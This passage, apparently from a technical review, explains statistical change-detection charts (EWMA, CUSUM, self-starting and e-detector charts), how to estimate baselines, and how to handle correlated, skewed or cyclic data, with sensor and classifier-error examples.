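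A 2005 paper by Zhang and Chen compared double and plain EWMA charts, both with λ = 0.1. The double chart detected a small shift of 0.22σ in 57.5 observations, and the plain chart took 69.2. With λ = 0.05, which gives it a memory similar to the double chart's, the plain chart also takes about 57.

That comparison still assumes that the shift is there from the first observation. Knoth and colleagues then placed it at the hundredth, with an ARL0 of 200 throughout:

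| Shift | EWMA | Double EWMA | Triple EWMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.22σ | 64.6 | 66.1 | 67.4 |
| 0.67σ | 15.3 | 16.4 | 18.3 |
| 1.1σ | 8.4 | 10.3 | 12.6 |
| 2.2σ | 4.0 | 6.3 | 8.5 |

Zero-state comparisons do not show this lag because all the data come from after the change, so a chart can give old observations more weight than new ones without slowing detection.

Knoth and colleagues examined the double progressive mean, which averages all the running averages since monitoring began. Its inventors reported that it beat the EWMA on the zero-state measure. On the same measure, an EWMA with λ = 0.007, which discounts old observations very slowly, beats the double progressive mean at every shift size. For changes after about the thirtieth observation, the double progressive mean is much slower than an ordinary EWMA, and its delay seems to grow without limit the later the change comes.

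The mixed EWMA-CUSUM chart, which Abbas and co-authors proposed in 2013, runs a CUSUM on the output of an EWMA. They compared it to a CUSUM with k = 0.5, but smoothing shrinks the variation in the data, so a mixed chart with λ = 0.25 effectively has a k of 0.19. Compared with a CUSUM with k = 0.19, the mixed chart detected a 0.5σ shift slightly faster if the shift came within the first five observations, and detected a 1.5σ shift more slowly regardless of when it came.

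In a few cases, a chart's inventors have withdrawn an advantage they had reported for it. The 2011 paper whose code left out the lower limit reported that an EWMA with an extra two-out-of-three rule took 34.4 observations to detect a shift of 0.25σ. The authors' 2015 correction raised this to 53.7, compared with 53.6 for a plain EWMA.

The best evidence in favour of compound charts comes from *Comparisons of steady-state optimal EWMA and DEWMA charts*, which avoids both flaws by tuning a double and a plain EWMA to the same shift and comparing them after they had been running for a while. The double EWMA was slightly faster at detecting exactly that shift in some situations, but the plain EWMA usually did much better when the actual shift was different. A user who does not know the size of the shift therefore has little reason to choose a double EWMA.

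### Matching the chart to the stream

Users monitoring a sensor or a production line often know the smallest shift that would do harm. A single CUSUM with k set to half that shift is then enough, or an EWMA if the people responding to alarms want an estimate of the current mean. If large jumps are also possible and isolated outliers are rare, a Shewhart limit at 4σ or slightly more is worth adding.

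For an error stream, where shifts are small and limits on individual predictions do not work, the best starting point is a CUSUM designed to detect the smallest rise worth acting on. If the user cannot specify the size of that rise, FOCuS is the better choice.

FOCuS is also the natural choice for any single stream where the shift could be anywhere from a tenth of a σ to several σ, if an ordinary computer handles the data. On a small device, or with thousands of streams, two CUSUMs with very different values of k cover most of the same range with a fixed amount of memory.

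A drawback of FOCuS on long streams is that it will eventually detect any lasting shift, however small. Knoth and colleagues criticise the assumption that a chart should find every shift as soon as possible, whether or not it matters in practice. If small shifts are harmless, Gary Lorden's 1971 version of the GLR test is more suitable. It runs a CUSUM for the smallest shift of interest and tests only starting times since that CUSUM was last at zero. For each starting time, it estimates a shift of at least that smallest size. Romano and colleagues found that FOCuS needs less computation than Lorden's method unless the smallest shift of interest is about 0.5σ or more.

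## Estimating the baseline and handling correlated or irregular data

The run lengths in the earlier tables are for a known baseline mean and standard deviation and independent, normally distributed observations. In practice, users estimate the baseline from past data, and streams often have correlated readings, outliers or daily cycles. Any of these can cut the ARL0 to a half, a fifth or a tenth of its intended value.

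Quality engineers study a sample of past data in Phase I, then monitor new data against it in Phase II. According to Jones-Farmer, Woodall and colleagues (2014), in *An Overview of Phase I Analysis for Process Improvement and Monitoring*, Phase I includes checking that the process was stable, choosing a suitable model of the baseline and estimating its parameters.

In Phase I for the sound sensor, the user plots a few weeks of readings, investigates any that look odd, and removes stretches that do not represent normal running, such as hours when the system was off. The user should remove data only for a known cause. For example, removing every reading beyond 2σ from in-control, normally distributed data shrinks the estimated standard deviation by 12%. By Siegmund's formula, this cuts the ARL0 of an upward CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 5 from 938 to about 330.

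### What a short baseline costs

The mean of 100 independent baseline readings has a standard error of 0.1σ. If the estimate is 0.1σ too low, every later deviation is 0.1σ too high, which has the same effect as lowering k from 0.5 to 0.4 and reduces the ARL0 of the upward CUSUM from 938 to about 415. If the estimate is 0.1σ too high, the ARL0 rises to about 2,260, and the chart detects real shifts more slowly. On a two-sided chart, an error in either direction increases false alarms, because the side that becomes more sensitive gains more alarms than the other side loses.

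Error in the estimated standard deviation matters nearly as much. An estimate from 100 readings is typically off by 7%, and one that is 7% too low cuts the same ARL0 to about 500.

These errors matter more when false alarms are supposed to be rare. On the sound sensor's 30-day chart, with h = 9.5, an error of 0.1σ in the mean causes a false alarm every 11 days. To keep the typical effect of an error in the mean to about 10% on each side of that chart, the user needs about 30,000 independent readings, or three weeks of data.

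Huberts, Schoonhoven and Does (2019), in *The effect of continuously updating control chart limits on control chart performance*, simulated 100,000 two-sided CUSUMs for each of several baseline lengths, all designed for an ARL0 of 370. Each point on the chart was the mean of five observations. With 200 such samples in the baseline, the middle 80% of charts gave a false alarm every 232 to 446 samples. With 2,000 the range was 323 to 386, and with five it was 15 to 600. (These figures come from the false alarm rates in the paper. The ARL0 values printed next to them are lower, at 106 to 401 for 200 samples, but they should match the rates, and Siegmund's formula supports the rates.)

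Zwetsloot and Woodall (2017), in *A head-to-head comparative study of the conditional performance of control charts*, compared three charts with a target ARL0 of 200 and baselines of 50 or 100 samples. The ARL0 varied least between baselines for the EWMA, more for the CUSUM and most for the Shewhart chart, whose ARL0 had a standard deviation of 1,362 when the baseline was 50 single readings. This large spread is less harmful than it looks, because the Shewhart chart had a longer ARL0 than a CUSUM set up from the same data for nearly every baseline. The Shewhart chart's ARL0 depends almost entirely on the estimated standard deviation, while an error in the estimated mean also shortens the ARL0 of the other two.

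Short production runs have the same problem. *An Adaptive Upper One-Sided Cumulative Sum Control Chart with Joint Parameter Optimization* (2026) sets a target of 30 for the truncated ARL and gives an expected range of 24 to 31 with 25 baseline samples. If the runs last 30 inspections, a truncated ARL of 24 means about 45% of them contain a false alarm, compared with 6% at the target. The paper recommends at least 100 baseline samples.

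### Thresholds that hold for most baselines

One way to correct for an estimated baseline is to adjust the threshold until the average ARL0, over all the baselines the user might have drawn, equals the target. Gandy and Kvaløy (2011), in *Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods*, show that this fails for the CUSUM. A few baselines lead to extremely long run lengths, which pull the average up, so the correction lowers the threshold slightly when it should raise it. *A Review of Measurement System Uncertainty Handoffs Across the Manufacturing Decision Lifecycle* (2026) similarly notes that estimated limits can make early false alarms more likely even when the average run length increases.

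Gandy and Kvaløy instead choose a threshold that gives at least the required ARL0 for 90% of baselines. Their method uses the *bootstrap*, which imitates the drawing of new samples by resampling the one at hand:

1. Estimate the mean and standard deviation from the n baseline readings, and find the threshold that gives the required ARL0 if these readings represent the true distribution.
2. Draw n readings from the baseline at random, with replacement, and estimate the mean and standard deviation again from this resample.
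3. Find the threshold that seems right when the resample is taken as the truth, and the threshold that a chart using the resample's estimates really needs on data from the original baseline. Record the shortfall.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, and raise the threshold from step 1 by enough to cover the shortfall in 90% of the resamples.

In a test on CUSUMs with a target ARL0 of 100 and a baseline of 50 readings, only about half of the charts reached the target without the adjustment, and more than 20% had an ARL0 below 50. With the adjustment, about 90% reached the target, and the detection delay increased only slightly.

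The method also helps with data that are not normally distributed. When Gandy and Kvaløy tested it on exponentially distributed readings, resampling the readings themselves worked well, particularly with a baseline of 500. Resampling from a fitted normal distribution missed the target.

Raising the limit to allow for estimation error delays detection by an amount that depends on the size of the baseline. If the standard deviation is known and the mean is estimated from 100 readings, an upward CUSUM with k = 0.5 needs h = 6.3 instead of 5 to guarantee an ARL0 of 938 for 90% of baselines. When the estimated mean happens to be right, this raises the delay in detecting a 1σ shift from 10.3 observations to 13. To reduce this loss, Capizzi and Masarotto (2020), in *Guaranteed in-control control chart performance with cautious parameter learning*, propose updating the estimates during monitoring,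 but with a delay.

A user with many similar streams can also use data from some to estimate the standard deviation of others. *A Review of Artificial Intelligence Impacting Statistical Process Monitoring and Future Directions* (2025) describes how factories that make a few items of each product subtract each product's target value and pool the deviations to estimate one standard deviation. A new sound sensor could likewise start with the standard deviation of the existing ones, provided all the sensors vary by the same amount.

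### Self-starting charts

Douglas Hawkins published a *self-starting* CUSUM in 1987 that needs only a few warm-up readings. It compares each new reading xₙ with the mean and standard deviation of the n − 1 readings before it:

Wₙ = (xₙ − mean of the first n − 1) / (standard deviation of the first n − 1).

These early estimates are rough, so Wₙ has heavier tails than a normal variable. The scaled value √((n − 1)/n) Wₙ follows Student's t distribution with n − 2 degrees of freedom. The chart converts this scaled value to the normal value with the same tail probability and feeds the result into an ordinary CUSUM.

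Suppose the first ten readings of a sensor have a mean of 90 and a standard deviation of 2, and the eleventh is 96. The eleventh reading is 3 standard deviations above the mean, so W is 3, and multiplying by √(10/11) gives 2.86. A t variable with 9 degrees of freedom exceeds 2.86 with probability 0.0094, and a standard normal variable exceeds 2.35 with the same probability. The CUSUM therefore adds 2.35 − k instead of 3 − k. After a thousand readings the correction is negligible.

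Lombard and Hawkins (2019), in *CUSUM Average Run Length*, explain that the published thresholds apply exactly to normal data because the converted values are independent and standard normal, whatever the true mean and standard deviation. Keefe, Woodall and Jones-Farmer (2015) had objected that the ARL0 still depends on which warm-up readings a user happens to get. Lombard and Hawkins reply that the method requires fresh warm-up readings after every alarm, so differences between warm-ups average out over many runs.

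That argument holds for users who follow the rule, but many will not. Bourazas, for example, advises users who have corrected a fault to restart from the earlier baseline data. This makes good use of the data, but the ARL0 is no longer exact. A user whose chart runs for months between alarms also sees too few runs for chance variation to average out.

A more practical weakness is *shift absorption*. If an alarm does not come soon after a shift, the shifted readings pull the running mean toward the new level and shrink the apparent deviation. After m baseline readings and j shifted ones, the next reading exceeds the running mean by an average of m/(m + j) times the shift. If a 1σ shift follows ten baseline readings, a CUSUM with k = 0.5 stops drifting upward after ten shifted readings. By then the shift has raised the sum by only about 2.2 on average, well short of a threshold of 5. With 100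 baseline readings, the shift could raise the sum by nearly 20.

Bourazas advises users to act on the first alarm, since the statistic may fall back while the fault continues. Bourazas also describes Bayesian versions, in which prior knowledge of the mean makes the baseline estimate absorb the shifted data more slowly.

### Updating and rolling baselines

Any chart that keeps re-estimating its baseline can absorb a shift into that baseline. In simulations by Huberts and colleagues on clean data, charts that began with five baseline samples and added 1,995 during monitoring ended up as reliable as those that began with 2,000. In another simulation, each sample had a 10% chance of starting a 3σ shift that lasted until the next alarm. When the operator discarded only the sample that set off the alarm, about 30% of the shifted samples entered the EWMA's baseline, and the chart then gave a false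 alarm about every 70 samples instead of every 370. When the operator could trace the start of each shift and remove all the shifted samples, the false alarm rate stayed close to its target.

Large shifts did little harm to an updated Shewhart chart because it caught them at once, but shifts of 0.5σ did much more harm because it missed most of them.

A *rolling baseline*, which uses only the most recent data, can also hide slow drift permanently. Suppose a wearing bearing raises the sound level by 0.02 decibels a day, and the baseline is the mean of the last 30 days. That mean lags the current level by about 15 days, so the apparent deviation settles at 0.3 decibels, or 0.15σ, however loud the bearing gets. A CUSUM with k = 0.5 subtracts 1 decibel from each deviation, so its sum never trends upward. With a fixed baseline, the sum would start to trend upward after 50 days.

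Zago and Capizzi (2023), in *Cautious learning*, treat the choice between fixed and continuously updated baseline estimates as a trade-off between bias and variance. Fixed estimates need a lot of data to be accurate, while undetected shifts can contaminate continuously updated ones. A workable compromise is to update from data old enough for faults to have been noticed. Where slow drift matters, the user should also compare each update with the original baseline, because many small, reasonable updates can add up to a large change.

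### Correlated observations

Readings taken close together in time are often similar, because whatever disturbed one reading has not died away by the next. The simplest model of this is the first-order autoregressive model,

xₙ = μ₀ + φ(xₙ₋₁ − μ₀) + eₙ,

where μ₀ is the baseline mean, φ is the correlation between neighbouring readings and the eₙ are independent random errors. Bourazas gives the effect on an upward CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 3.502, designed for an ARL0 of 200. With φ = 0.5 the ARL0 is 38, and with φ = −0.5 it is 743.

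When readings are positively correlated, high values come in runs, and a CUSUM responds to these runs as it would to a small shift. If the readings follow a first-order autoregressive model with coefficient φ, the variance of a sum of many readings is about (1 + φ)/(1 − φ) times what it would be if they were independent. For φ = 0.5 this factor is 3, so the standard deviation of the sum is about 1.7 times as large. For φ = −0.5 the factor is a third, because a high reading tends to be followed by a low one that partly cancels it.

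Correlation also makes the baseline estimates less accurate. With φ = 0.5, the mean of 100 readings is no more precise than the mean of 33 independent ones. The error in the standard deviation depends on how it is estimated. For single readings, Zwetsloot and Woodall use the *moving range*, the average absolute difference between neighbouring readings divided by 1.128. Positive correlation makes these differences smaller, so with φ = 0.5 the estimate is about 29% too low. That error alone would cut an ARL0 of 938 to about 94.

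The standard remedy for correlated data is to fit a time-series model to the baseline, forecast each reading from the ones before it, and run the chart on the forecast errors, or *residuals*. If the model is right, the residuals are independent and the usual thresholds apply. *High-Dimensional Statistical Process Control via Manifold Fitting and Learning* (2025) describes recent methods that also remove the correlation before applying a conventional chart.

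The drawback is that the forecasts adapt to the shift. Suppose the sound sensor has φ = 0.5 and the worn bearing adds 2 decibels. The first reading after the shift is 2 decibels above its forecast on average. The next forecast includes half of the rise, so from then on the average residual is 1 decibel. The residuals have a standard deviation of 1.73 decibels, so a shift of 1σ in the readings becomes a lasting shift of 0.58 standard deviations in the residuals. With φ = 0.9 it would be 0.23 standard deviations.

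The user should therefore set k to half the shift that remains in the residuals. With k = 0.29 and h = 15.4, the 30-day chart detects the worn bearing in about 50 minutes, compared with 19 minutes for independent readings. With k left at 0.5 and h = 9.5, detection would take about 70 minutes.

Residuals from an EWMA forecast, a remedy listed in the 2025 review of artificial intelligence in process monitoring, lose even more of the shift. The EWMA eventually catches up with the new mean, so the average residual shrinks to zero. With λ = 0.2, a shift of δ adds only 5δ to the total of all later residuals, so a small shift may never raise an alarm.

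The model also has to be accurate. If the true φ is 0.5 and the user estimates 0.4, an ordinary error for a baseline of 75 readings, the residuals will still be somewhat correlated. By a continuous approximation like Siegmund's, the 30-day chart would then give a false alarm about every two and a half days.

**Recalibrating the threshold.** The user can instead keep the original readings and raise the threshold. Gandy and Kvaløy's resampling draws readings one at a time, which destroys the correlation, so correlated data should be resampled in blocks. The user cuts the baseline into blocks much longer than the correlation lasts, say two hours if it dies out within ten minutes, joins randomly chosen blocks into long artificial streams, and searches for the threshold that gives the required ARL0 on them. This requires no time-series model, but it assumes that the baseline contains everything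 that can happen in normal running, which is doubtful when the required ARL0 is longer than the baseline.

Recalibration also slows detection. In the sound sensor example, the threshold must be roughly three times as high, and the delay is again about 50 minutes. Both methods are slower than a chart on independent data because correlated readings contain less information about the mean.

Keeping only every fifth reading reduces a correlation of 0.5 to 0.03 but discards the other four. The 30-day chart then takes about 80 minutes to detect the worn bearing. Averaging each block of five readings retains more information, but neighbouring averages still have a correlation of 0.17. Blocks of 30 reduce the correlation to 0.02, but the chart then gets only two points an hour.

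### Outliers and skewed data

The effect of occasional outliers on a chart depends on how much the chart averages. Lucas and Saccucci studied data in which 1%, 3% or 10% of readings came from a distribution three times as wide as the rest, with the overall standard deviation unchanged. For an EWMA with a large λ, the ARL0 falls substantially as the outliers become more common. A Shewhart chart (λ = 1) designed for an ARL0 of 500 has an ARL0 of about 240 with 1% outliers and about 60 with 10%. For a small λ, the run lengths tend to increase, because an average over many readings is close to normal even when the readings are not.

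Lucas and Saccucci also tested a *two-in-a-row rule*. The chart ignores a single reading more than 4σ from the baseline mean, but two such readings in a row trigger an alarm. This delays the detection of a very large shift by one observation, but it removes false alarms from sensor glitches that last only one reading. They advise against using the rule routinely, since outliers are a sign of a quality problem. For a sensor, the user can follow that advice by logging every ignored reading and investigating if the count rises.

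Skewed data need a higher threshold rather than an outlier rule. With k = 0.5, raising h by one unit multiplies a large ARL0 by about 2.7 for normal readings but only about 1.8 for exponentially distributed ones, such as many waiting times. A threshold from a normal table therefore gives far too many false alarms on such data. The user can calibrate h by resampling the baseline, or use a chart whose false-alarm guarantee holds for any distribution.

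### Cycles, batches and very long streams

A daily cycle looks like a shift that comes and goes. If the sound level follows a smooth daily curve that rises and falls by 1σ around its mean, a CUSUM with k = 0.5 climbs by about 157 during the loudest third of the day. With a threshold of 9.5, the chart raises a false alarm every day.

The remedy is to chart the difference between each reading and the value expected at that time. Gandy and Kvaløy do this with a regression model fitted to the baseline. Its inputs can include the hour, the day of the week and anything else that affects the readings, such as whether the ventilation system is on. Their bootstrap must then resample each reading together with its inputs, so that the threshold allows for errors in the regression.

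For binary outcomes, which are common in medical monitoring, Gandy and Kvaløy describe a CUSUM based on logistic regression, which gives the expected probability p of the outcome in each case. The same chart can monitor a classifier's errors, with p as the expected probability of an error for each input. If the chart is designed to detect a doubling of the odds of an error, a wrong prediction adds log(2/(1 + p)) to the CUSUM and a correct one subtracts log(1 + p). On an easy input with p = 5%, an error adds 0.64 and a correct answer subtracts 0.05. On a hard input with p = 30%, an error adds 0.43 and a correct answer subtracts 0.26. If hard inputs become more common, the error rate rises but the chart raises no alarm, because the model is doing as well as expected on each kind of input. Detecting the change in inputs requires a second chart.

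A simpler method needs no model: it subtracts from each reading the one taken at the same minute a week earlier. The difference of two independent readings has a standard deviation 1.4 times that of a single reading, and a lasting shift disappears from the differences after a week.

When the mean varies slightly from one batch to the next, averaging more observations per batch reduces only the variation within batches, as Lucas and Saccucci point out for chemical processes. Suppose a classifier's true error rate averages 10% but varies from day to day with a standard deviation of one percentage point. For a daily batch of 1,000 predictions, the usual formula √(p(1 − p)/n) gives a standard deviation of 0.95 points, but the actual standard deviation of the daily error rate is 1.38. Shewhart limits at three times the smaller figure would give a false alarm on 4% of days. With 10,000 predictions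 a day, limits set the same way would give one on 39% of days. The user should estimate the standard deviation from the daily error rates, which include both kinds of variation.

Even a correct baseline leads to unwanted alarms in a very long stream, because the mean of a real process never stays exactly the same. A lasting change of 0.2 decibels (0.1σ) in the sound sensor triggers an alarm on the 30-day chart every 11 days. *Sequential Bayesian Monitoring for Recoverable and Drifting Processes* (2026) tests whether the drifting mean is still inside a tolerance region that the user chose in advance, instead of testing for any change.

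A CUSUM can do something similar by treating the edge of that region as the baseline. If shifts up to 0.25σ are harmless and a shift of 1σ matters, k should be halfway between them, at 0.625. With h = 11.4, the upward chart gives an alarm about every 30 days when the mean is at the edge of the region, and far less often when it is in the middle. The delay in detecting the worn bearing rises from 19 minutes to 30.

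### Checks on past data

The table shows what to calculate from n baseline readings to check for each of these faults, and the values that stable, independent, normal readings would give.

| Fault | Calculation | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Unstable mean | Difference between the means of the first and second halves | Within ±4σ/√n |
| Correlation | Correlation between each reading and the next | Within ±2/√n |
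| Correlation or slow drift | Moving-range estimate of σ divided by the ordinary standard deviation | About 1 (0.71 if φ = 0.5) |
| Outliers | Share of readings beyond 4σ | About 1 in 15,800 |
| Cycles | Mean for each hour and each day of the week | No pattern that repeats from week to week |
| Variation between batches | Standard deviation of batch error rates divided by √(p(1 − p)/batch size) | About 1 (1.45 in the example with 1,000 predictions a day) |

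With a long baseline, these checks are very sensitive, so the size of a departure matters more than whether it falls just outside the range. With a short baseline, they can miss real faults. *Using Transcripts for Nonparametric Monitoring of Serial Dependence* (2026) analyses 70 consecutive yields from a chemical process. With only 70 values, any correlation within ±0.24 is compatible with independence. The paper also presents charts that monitor the independence of a stream, whatever its distribution. Their alarms on the chemical data confirm that successive yields are related.

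The most direct test is to run the chart on past data not used to set it up. At the intended threshold, 90 days of the sound sensor should give only three false alarms, too few to judge the chart by. Temporarily lowering h to 5 reduces the ARL0 to 469, so the same 90 days should give about 276 false alarms, and the count would rarely fall outside 240 to 310 by chance. A count of 500 would mean that some assumption has failed, and the times of the alarms often show which. Alarms at the same hour each day suggest a cycle, and alarms on isolated readings suggest outliers.

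The user can also add artificial faults to the past data. Adding 2 decibels to every reading after a random moment, and repeating this for many moments, measures how long the chart actually takes to detect the worn bearing. Adding a slow ramp of 0.02 decibels a day tests whether an updating baseline would hide the wear.

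## Thresholds that hold without knowing the distribution

Every threshold so far depends on the baseline distribution, which users rarely know, and they may have too little baseline data to resample. Some charts instead use a threshold that guarantees the ARL0 for every distribution in a class.

One group of such charts replaces each observation by its rank among the observations so far. If the observations are independent and nothing has changed, every ordering is equally likely, so the newest of n observations is the largest with probability 1/n. A chart that uses only ranks therefore has the same ARL0 for all continuous distributions, and one table of thresholds works for all of them. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026), in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, list rank-based charts by Gordon and Pollak (1994) and Hawkins and Deng (2010). They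 note that the idea is hard to extend to several measurements at once, which have no single natural order. Ranks also help little on an error stream, where almost all observations are tied.

### Betting against the baseline

*E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2023) gives a more general method, which can be explained as gambling. A gambler bets one unit that the baseline is wrong, then bets the whole balance again on each new observation. As long as the baseline holds, every bet is fair or unfavourable. An *e-process* is a statistic that behaves like this gambler's balance. It is never negative, and while the baseline holds, its expected value is at most 1 at any *stopping time*, meaning any rule for when to stop that uses only the data so far.

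The time of the change is unknown, so the gambler stakes a new unit before every observation and adds up the balances of all the bets. After N observations the gambler has staked N units. This total is an example of an *e-detector*, a statistic that is never negative and whose expected value at any stopping time, when there is no change, is at most the expected number of observations up to then.

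Suppose the chart raises an alarm when the e-detector M reaches a level b, and call the time of that alarm N. Then

ARL0 = E(N) ≥ E(M at time N) ≥ b.

The first inequality follows from the definition of an e-detector, and the second holds because M is at least b when the alarm comes. If there is some chance that the alarm never comes, the ARL0 is infinite. To guarantee an ARL0 of 1,000, the user sets the threshold at 1,000. This requires no simulation, and the guarantee holds for every baseline under which the bets are fair or unfavourable.

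Let Lₙ be the factor by which observation n multiplies every open bet. On baseline data its average, given everything seen before, must be at most 1. The total then follows the Shiryaev–Roberts recursion,

Rₙ = Lₙ × (Rₙ₋₁ + 1), with R₀ = 0,

which adds the new stake before multiplying. The CUSUM version keeps only the largest bet and replaces it with a fresh stake whenever it has fallen below 1:

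Cₙ = Lₙ × max(Cₙ₋₁, 1), with C₀ = 0.

The largest bet cannot exceed the total, so C is also an e-detector. When Lₙ is a likelihood ratio, the logarithm of C is Page's CUSUM.

### The error stream again

Suppose a classifier's baseline error rate is at most 10% and the user wants to detect a rise to 15%. As before, the likelihood ratio is 1.5 for a wrong prediction and 0.944 for a correct one. At an error rate of exactly 10% the average factor is 0.1 × 1.5 + 0.9 × 0.944 = 1, so the bet is fair. At 8% it is 0.989, and the gambler loses money on average. Five predictions, of which the first and last are wrong, give these values:

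| Prediction | Factor | CUSUM version | Shiryaev–Roberts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (wrong) | 1.5 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 2 (correct) | 0.944 | 1.42 | 2.36 |
| 3 (correct) | 0.944 | 1.34 | 3.17 |
| 4 (correct) | 0.944 | 1.26 | 3.94 |
| 5 (wrong) | 1.5 | 1.90 | 7.41 |

After a rise to 15%, the logarithm of a bet grows by 0.0122 per prediction on average, so a single bet takes about log(1,000)/0.0122 = 565 predictions to reach a threshold of 1,000. Shin and colleagues prove an upper limit on the worst-case delay. Their limit adds a term for the variance of the log-likelihood ratio and is 748 predictions here.

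The actual delays are shorter. The table below compares three charts with a required ARL0 of 1,000, using standard approximations for error streams. The delays are for a rise that is present from the start.

| Chart | Threshold | ARL0 at a 10% error rate | Delay at 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM with a calibrated threshold | 13 | 1,000 | 140 |
| Shiryaev–Roberts | 1,000 | 1,100 | 190 |
| CUSUM with the guaranteed threshold | 1,000 | 100,000 | 490 |

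The guaranteed threshold is almost exact for the Shiryaev–Roberts version. At an error rate of 10%, its ARL0 equals the average value of R at the alarm, which is above 1,000 only because the last error pushes R past the threshold. R reaches the threshold much sooner than the 565 predictions imply because it adds up many bets that started at about the same time, and none of them has to grow a thousandfold. For the CUSUM version, 1,000 is far too high, so Shin and colleagues recommend Shiryaev–Roberts whenever the user cannot calibrate the threshold.

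They also simulated a stream whose success rate rose from 0.5 to 0.6, with a required ARL0 of 500. A CUSUM designed for exactly this change, with its threshold calibrated by simulation, had a worst average delay of 91.3 observations over the change times they tried. A generalized likelihood ratio chart, also calibrated, had a worst average delay of 123.7. The Shiryaev–Roberts e-detector came between the two, although its threshold was simply 500 and its design allowed for any new rate from 0.51 to 0.99. It detected late changes, close to the 500th observation, faster than the CUSUM did.

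The guarantee holds even if the error rate drifts and errors depend on one another, as long as the chance of an error, given everything so far, never exceeds 10% before the change. A model whose errors come in bursts can break this condition even if its average error rate is only 5%.

For an error stream, however, the calibrated CUSUM gives the same protection. Lowering the chance of any error can only lower the CUSUM's sum, so the worst baseline in the class is the one with independent errors at exactly 10%. A threshold calibrated for that baseline is safe for all the others. Here the e-detector removes the need for a simulation but adds about 50 predictions of delay.

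### Readings with no known distribution

E-detectors are more useful when no single baseline is the worst one, as with sensor readings of unknown distribution. Suppose we assume only that the sound sensor never reads below 80 decibels while the system runs and that its baseline mean is at most 90. Then, for a reading x, the factor L = (x − 80)/10 is never negative and averages at most 1 on the baseline, whatever the distribution. Readings of 92, 95, 90 and 93 give factors of 1.2, 1.5, 1.0 and 1.3, which bring the Shiryaev–Roberts total to 1.2, 3.3, 4.3 and 6.9.

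If the readings after the bearing wears are in fact normal, with a mean of 92 and a standard deviation of 2, the logarithm of a bet grows by 0.168 per reading on average. With a threshold of 43,200, set for one false alarm in 30 days, the first-order delay is 64 minutes, compared with 21 minutes by the same formula for a CUSUM designed for normal data. If the only safe lower limit were 0 decibels, the factor would be x/90 and the delay about eight hours.

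The extra delay comes from the assumption itself. Suppose a baseline has one reading in six at 80 decibels and the rest distributed like readings from a worn bearing. Its mean is 90, so it belongs to the class, and the chart can rule it out only by collecting many readings without an 80 among them. Ram and Ramdas (2026), in *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means*, prove that when ARL0 is large, no detector that guarantees that ARL0 over a whole class can have a worst average delay much below log(ARL0)/KL. Here KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the new distribution to the *closest* baseline in the class. They also construct a detector for bounded data that reaches this limit.

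A smaller bet, L = 1 + λ(x/m − 1), stakes only a fraction λ of the balance on each observation. Here x is the observation, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and m is the largest baseline mean. The best λ depends on the distribution after the change, so Shin and colleagues run many values side by side and average the results. The average is also an e-detector, but picking the best result in hindsight would not give one. With an average of ten bets, the best one has to grow at most ten times as large to raise an alarm, which adds at most about 190 predictions to the first-order delay on the error stream.

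One test of the method used the score margins of the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team, over eight seasons. The assumptions were that no margin exceeds 80 points and that the baseline average is −1 or worse, and the threshold was set at 1,000 games, or about 12 seasons. The Shiryaev–Roberts version, which averages 190 bets, raised its alarm on 10 March 2015, in the season when the star player LeBron James returned to the team. The CUSUM version, with the same threshold, raised its alarm on 6 February 2016.

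Another way to get a guarantee from bounded data is to apply a general inequality for bounded variables to an ordinary CUSUM. Stamtelis and Koutsopoulos (2026), in *Sequential Testing on Complex and High Dimensional Data Streams*, do this for the errors of a model that predicts or reconstructs its input. The model has trained only on baseline data, so its errors should grow when the data change. Their chart, CUR-CUSUM, clips each error e to the range from −C to C and computes

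φ = (e − μ)² − σ²,

where μ and σ are the baseline mean and standard deviation of the clipped errors. On average φ is zero on the baseline and rises if the errors become larger or more variable. The chart sums φ − c, resetting at zero, where c is half the smallest rise worth detecting. A threshold of 2C⁴·log(ARL0)/c guarantees the ARL0 if the errors are independent.

This threshold is very high. For σ = 1, C = 3, an ARL0 of 10,000 and a target rise of 1 (a doubling of the variance), it is 2,984, and the limit on the delay is about 6,000 observations. If the errors were known to be normal with a mean of zero, a threshold of 32 would give the same guarantee and a delay of about 64 observations. Stamtelis and Koutsopoulos treat μ and σ as known, so the guarantee does not cover errors in estimating the baseline. The chart also misses changes that make the model's errors smaller.

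### Limits on early false alarms

A large ARL0 does not rule out frequent early false alarms. Ramdas (2026), in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control*, gives the example of a rule that raises an alarm at the first observation if a coin lands heads and at the seventh if it lands tails. Its ARL0 is 4, but half of its false alarms come at the first observation.

A more realistic example is a Shewhart chart for an upward shift with a limit of 1.28σ for the first observation and 2.36σ afterward. Its ARL0 is 100, and it has a 10% chance of a false alarm at the first observation. If a 1σ shift is present from the start, the chart detects it at the first observation 39% of the time. The stricter later limit raises the worst-case delay to 11.5 observations, compared with 10.8 for an ordinary Shewhart chart with the same ARL0. A CUSUM with a head start similarly detects initial shifts faster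 in exchange for a longer worst-case delay.

E-detectors exclude rules like these because, with a threshold of b, the chance of a false alarm by time t is at most t/b. For b = 1,000, the chance of a false alarm within the first 100 observations is at most 10%, close to the 9.5% for a chart whose time to a false alarm follows a geometric distribution with mean 1,000. In the Shewhart example, any rule that meets this limit at an ARL0 of 100 detects the 1σ shift at the first observation at most 9.2% of the time.

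The limit also holds when the data determine how long the monitoring lasts. If monitoring ends at a stopping time s, the chance of a false alarm by then is at most E(s)/b. Suppose a team monitors a new model until it has made 20 mistakes, which takes 200 predictions on average at an error rate of 10%. With b = 1,000, the chance of a false alarm in that period is at most 20%.

Limiting false alarms at every stopping time, even one that depends on the data, is a stronger property than limiting them at every fixed time. In another of Ramdas's examples, a coin toss at the first step determines whether a false alarm comes at a random step among the first five (heads) or at step 20 (tails). The chance of an alarm by time t never exceeds t/10. But someone who sees the coin and watches for five steps after heads and one step after tails will see a false alarm half the time, while watching for three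 steps on average. The stronger property would allow at most 30%.

Ramdas proves that e-detectors are exactly the class with this stronger property, since any rule that obeys the bound E(s)/b for every stopping time s can be written as an e-detector with threshold b. The proof uses a statistic that stays at zero until the alarm and then jumps to b, so it shows which guarantee e-detectors provide but doesn't help in designing a chart.

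### Dropping the limit on the baseline

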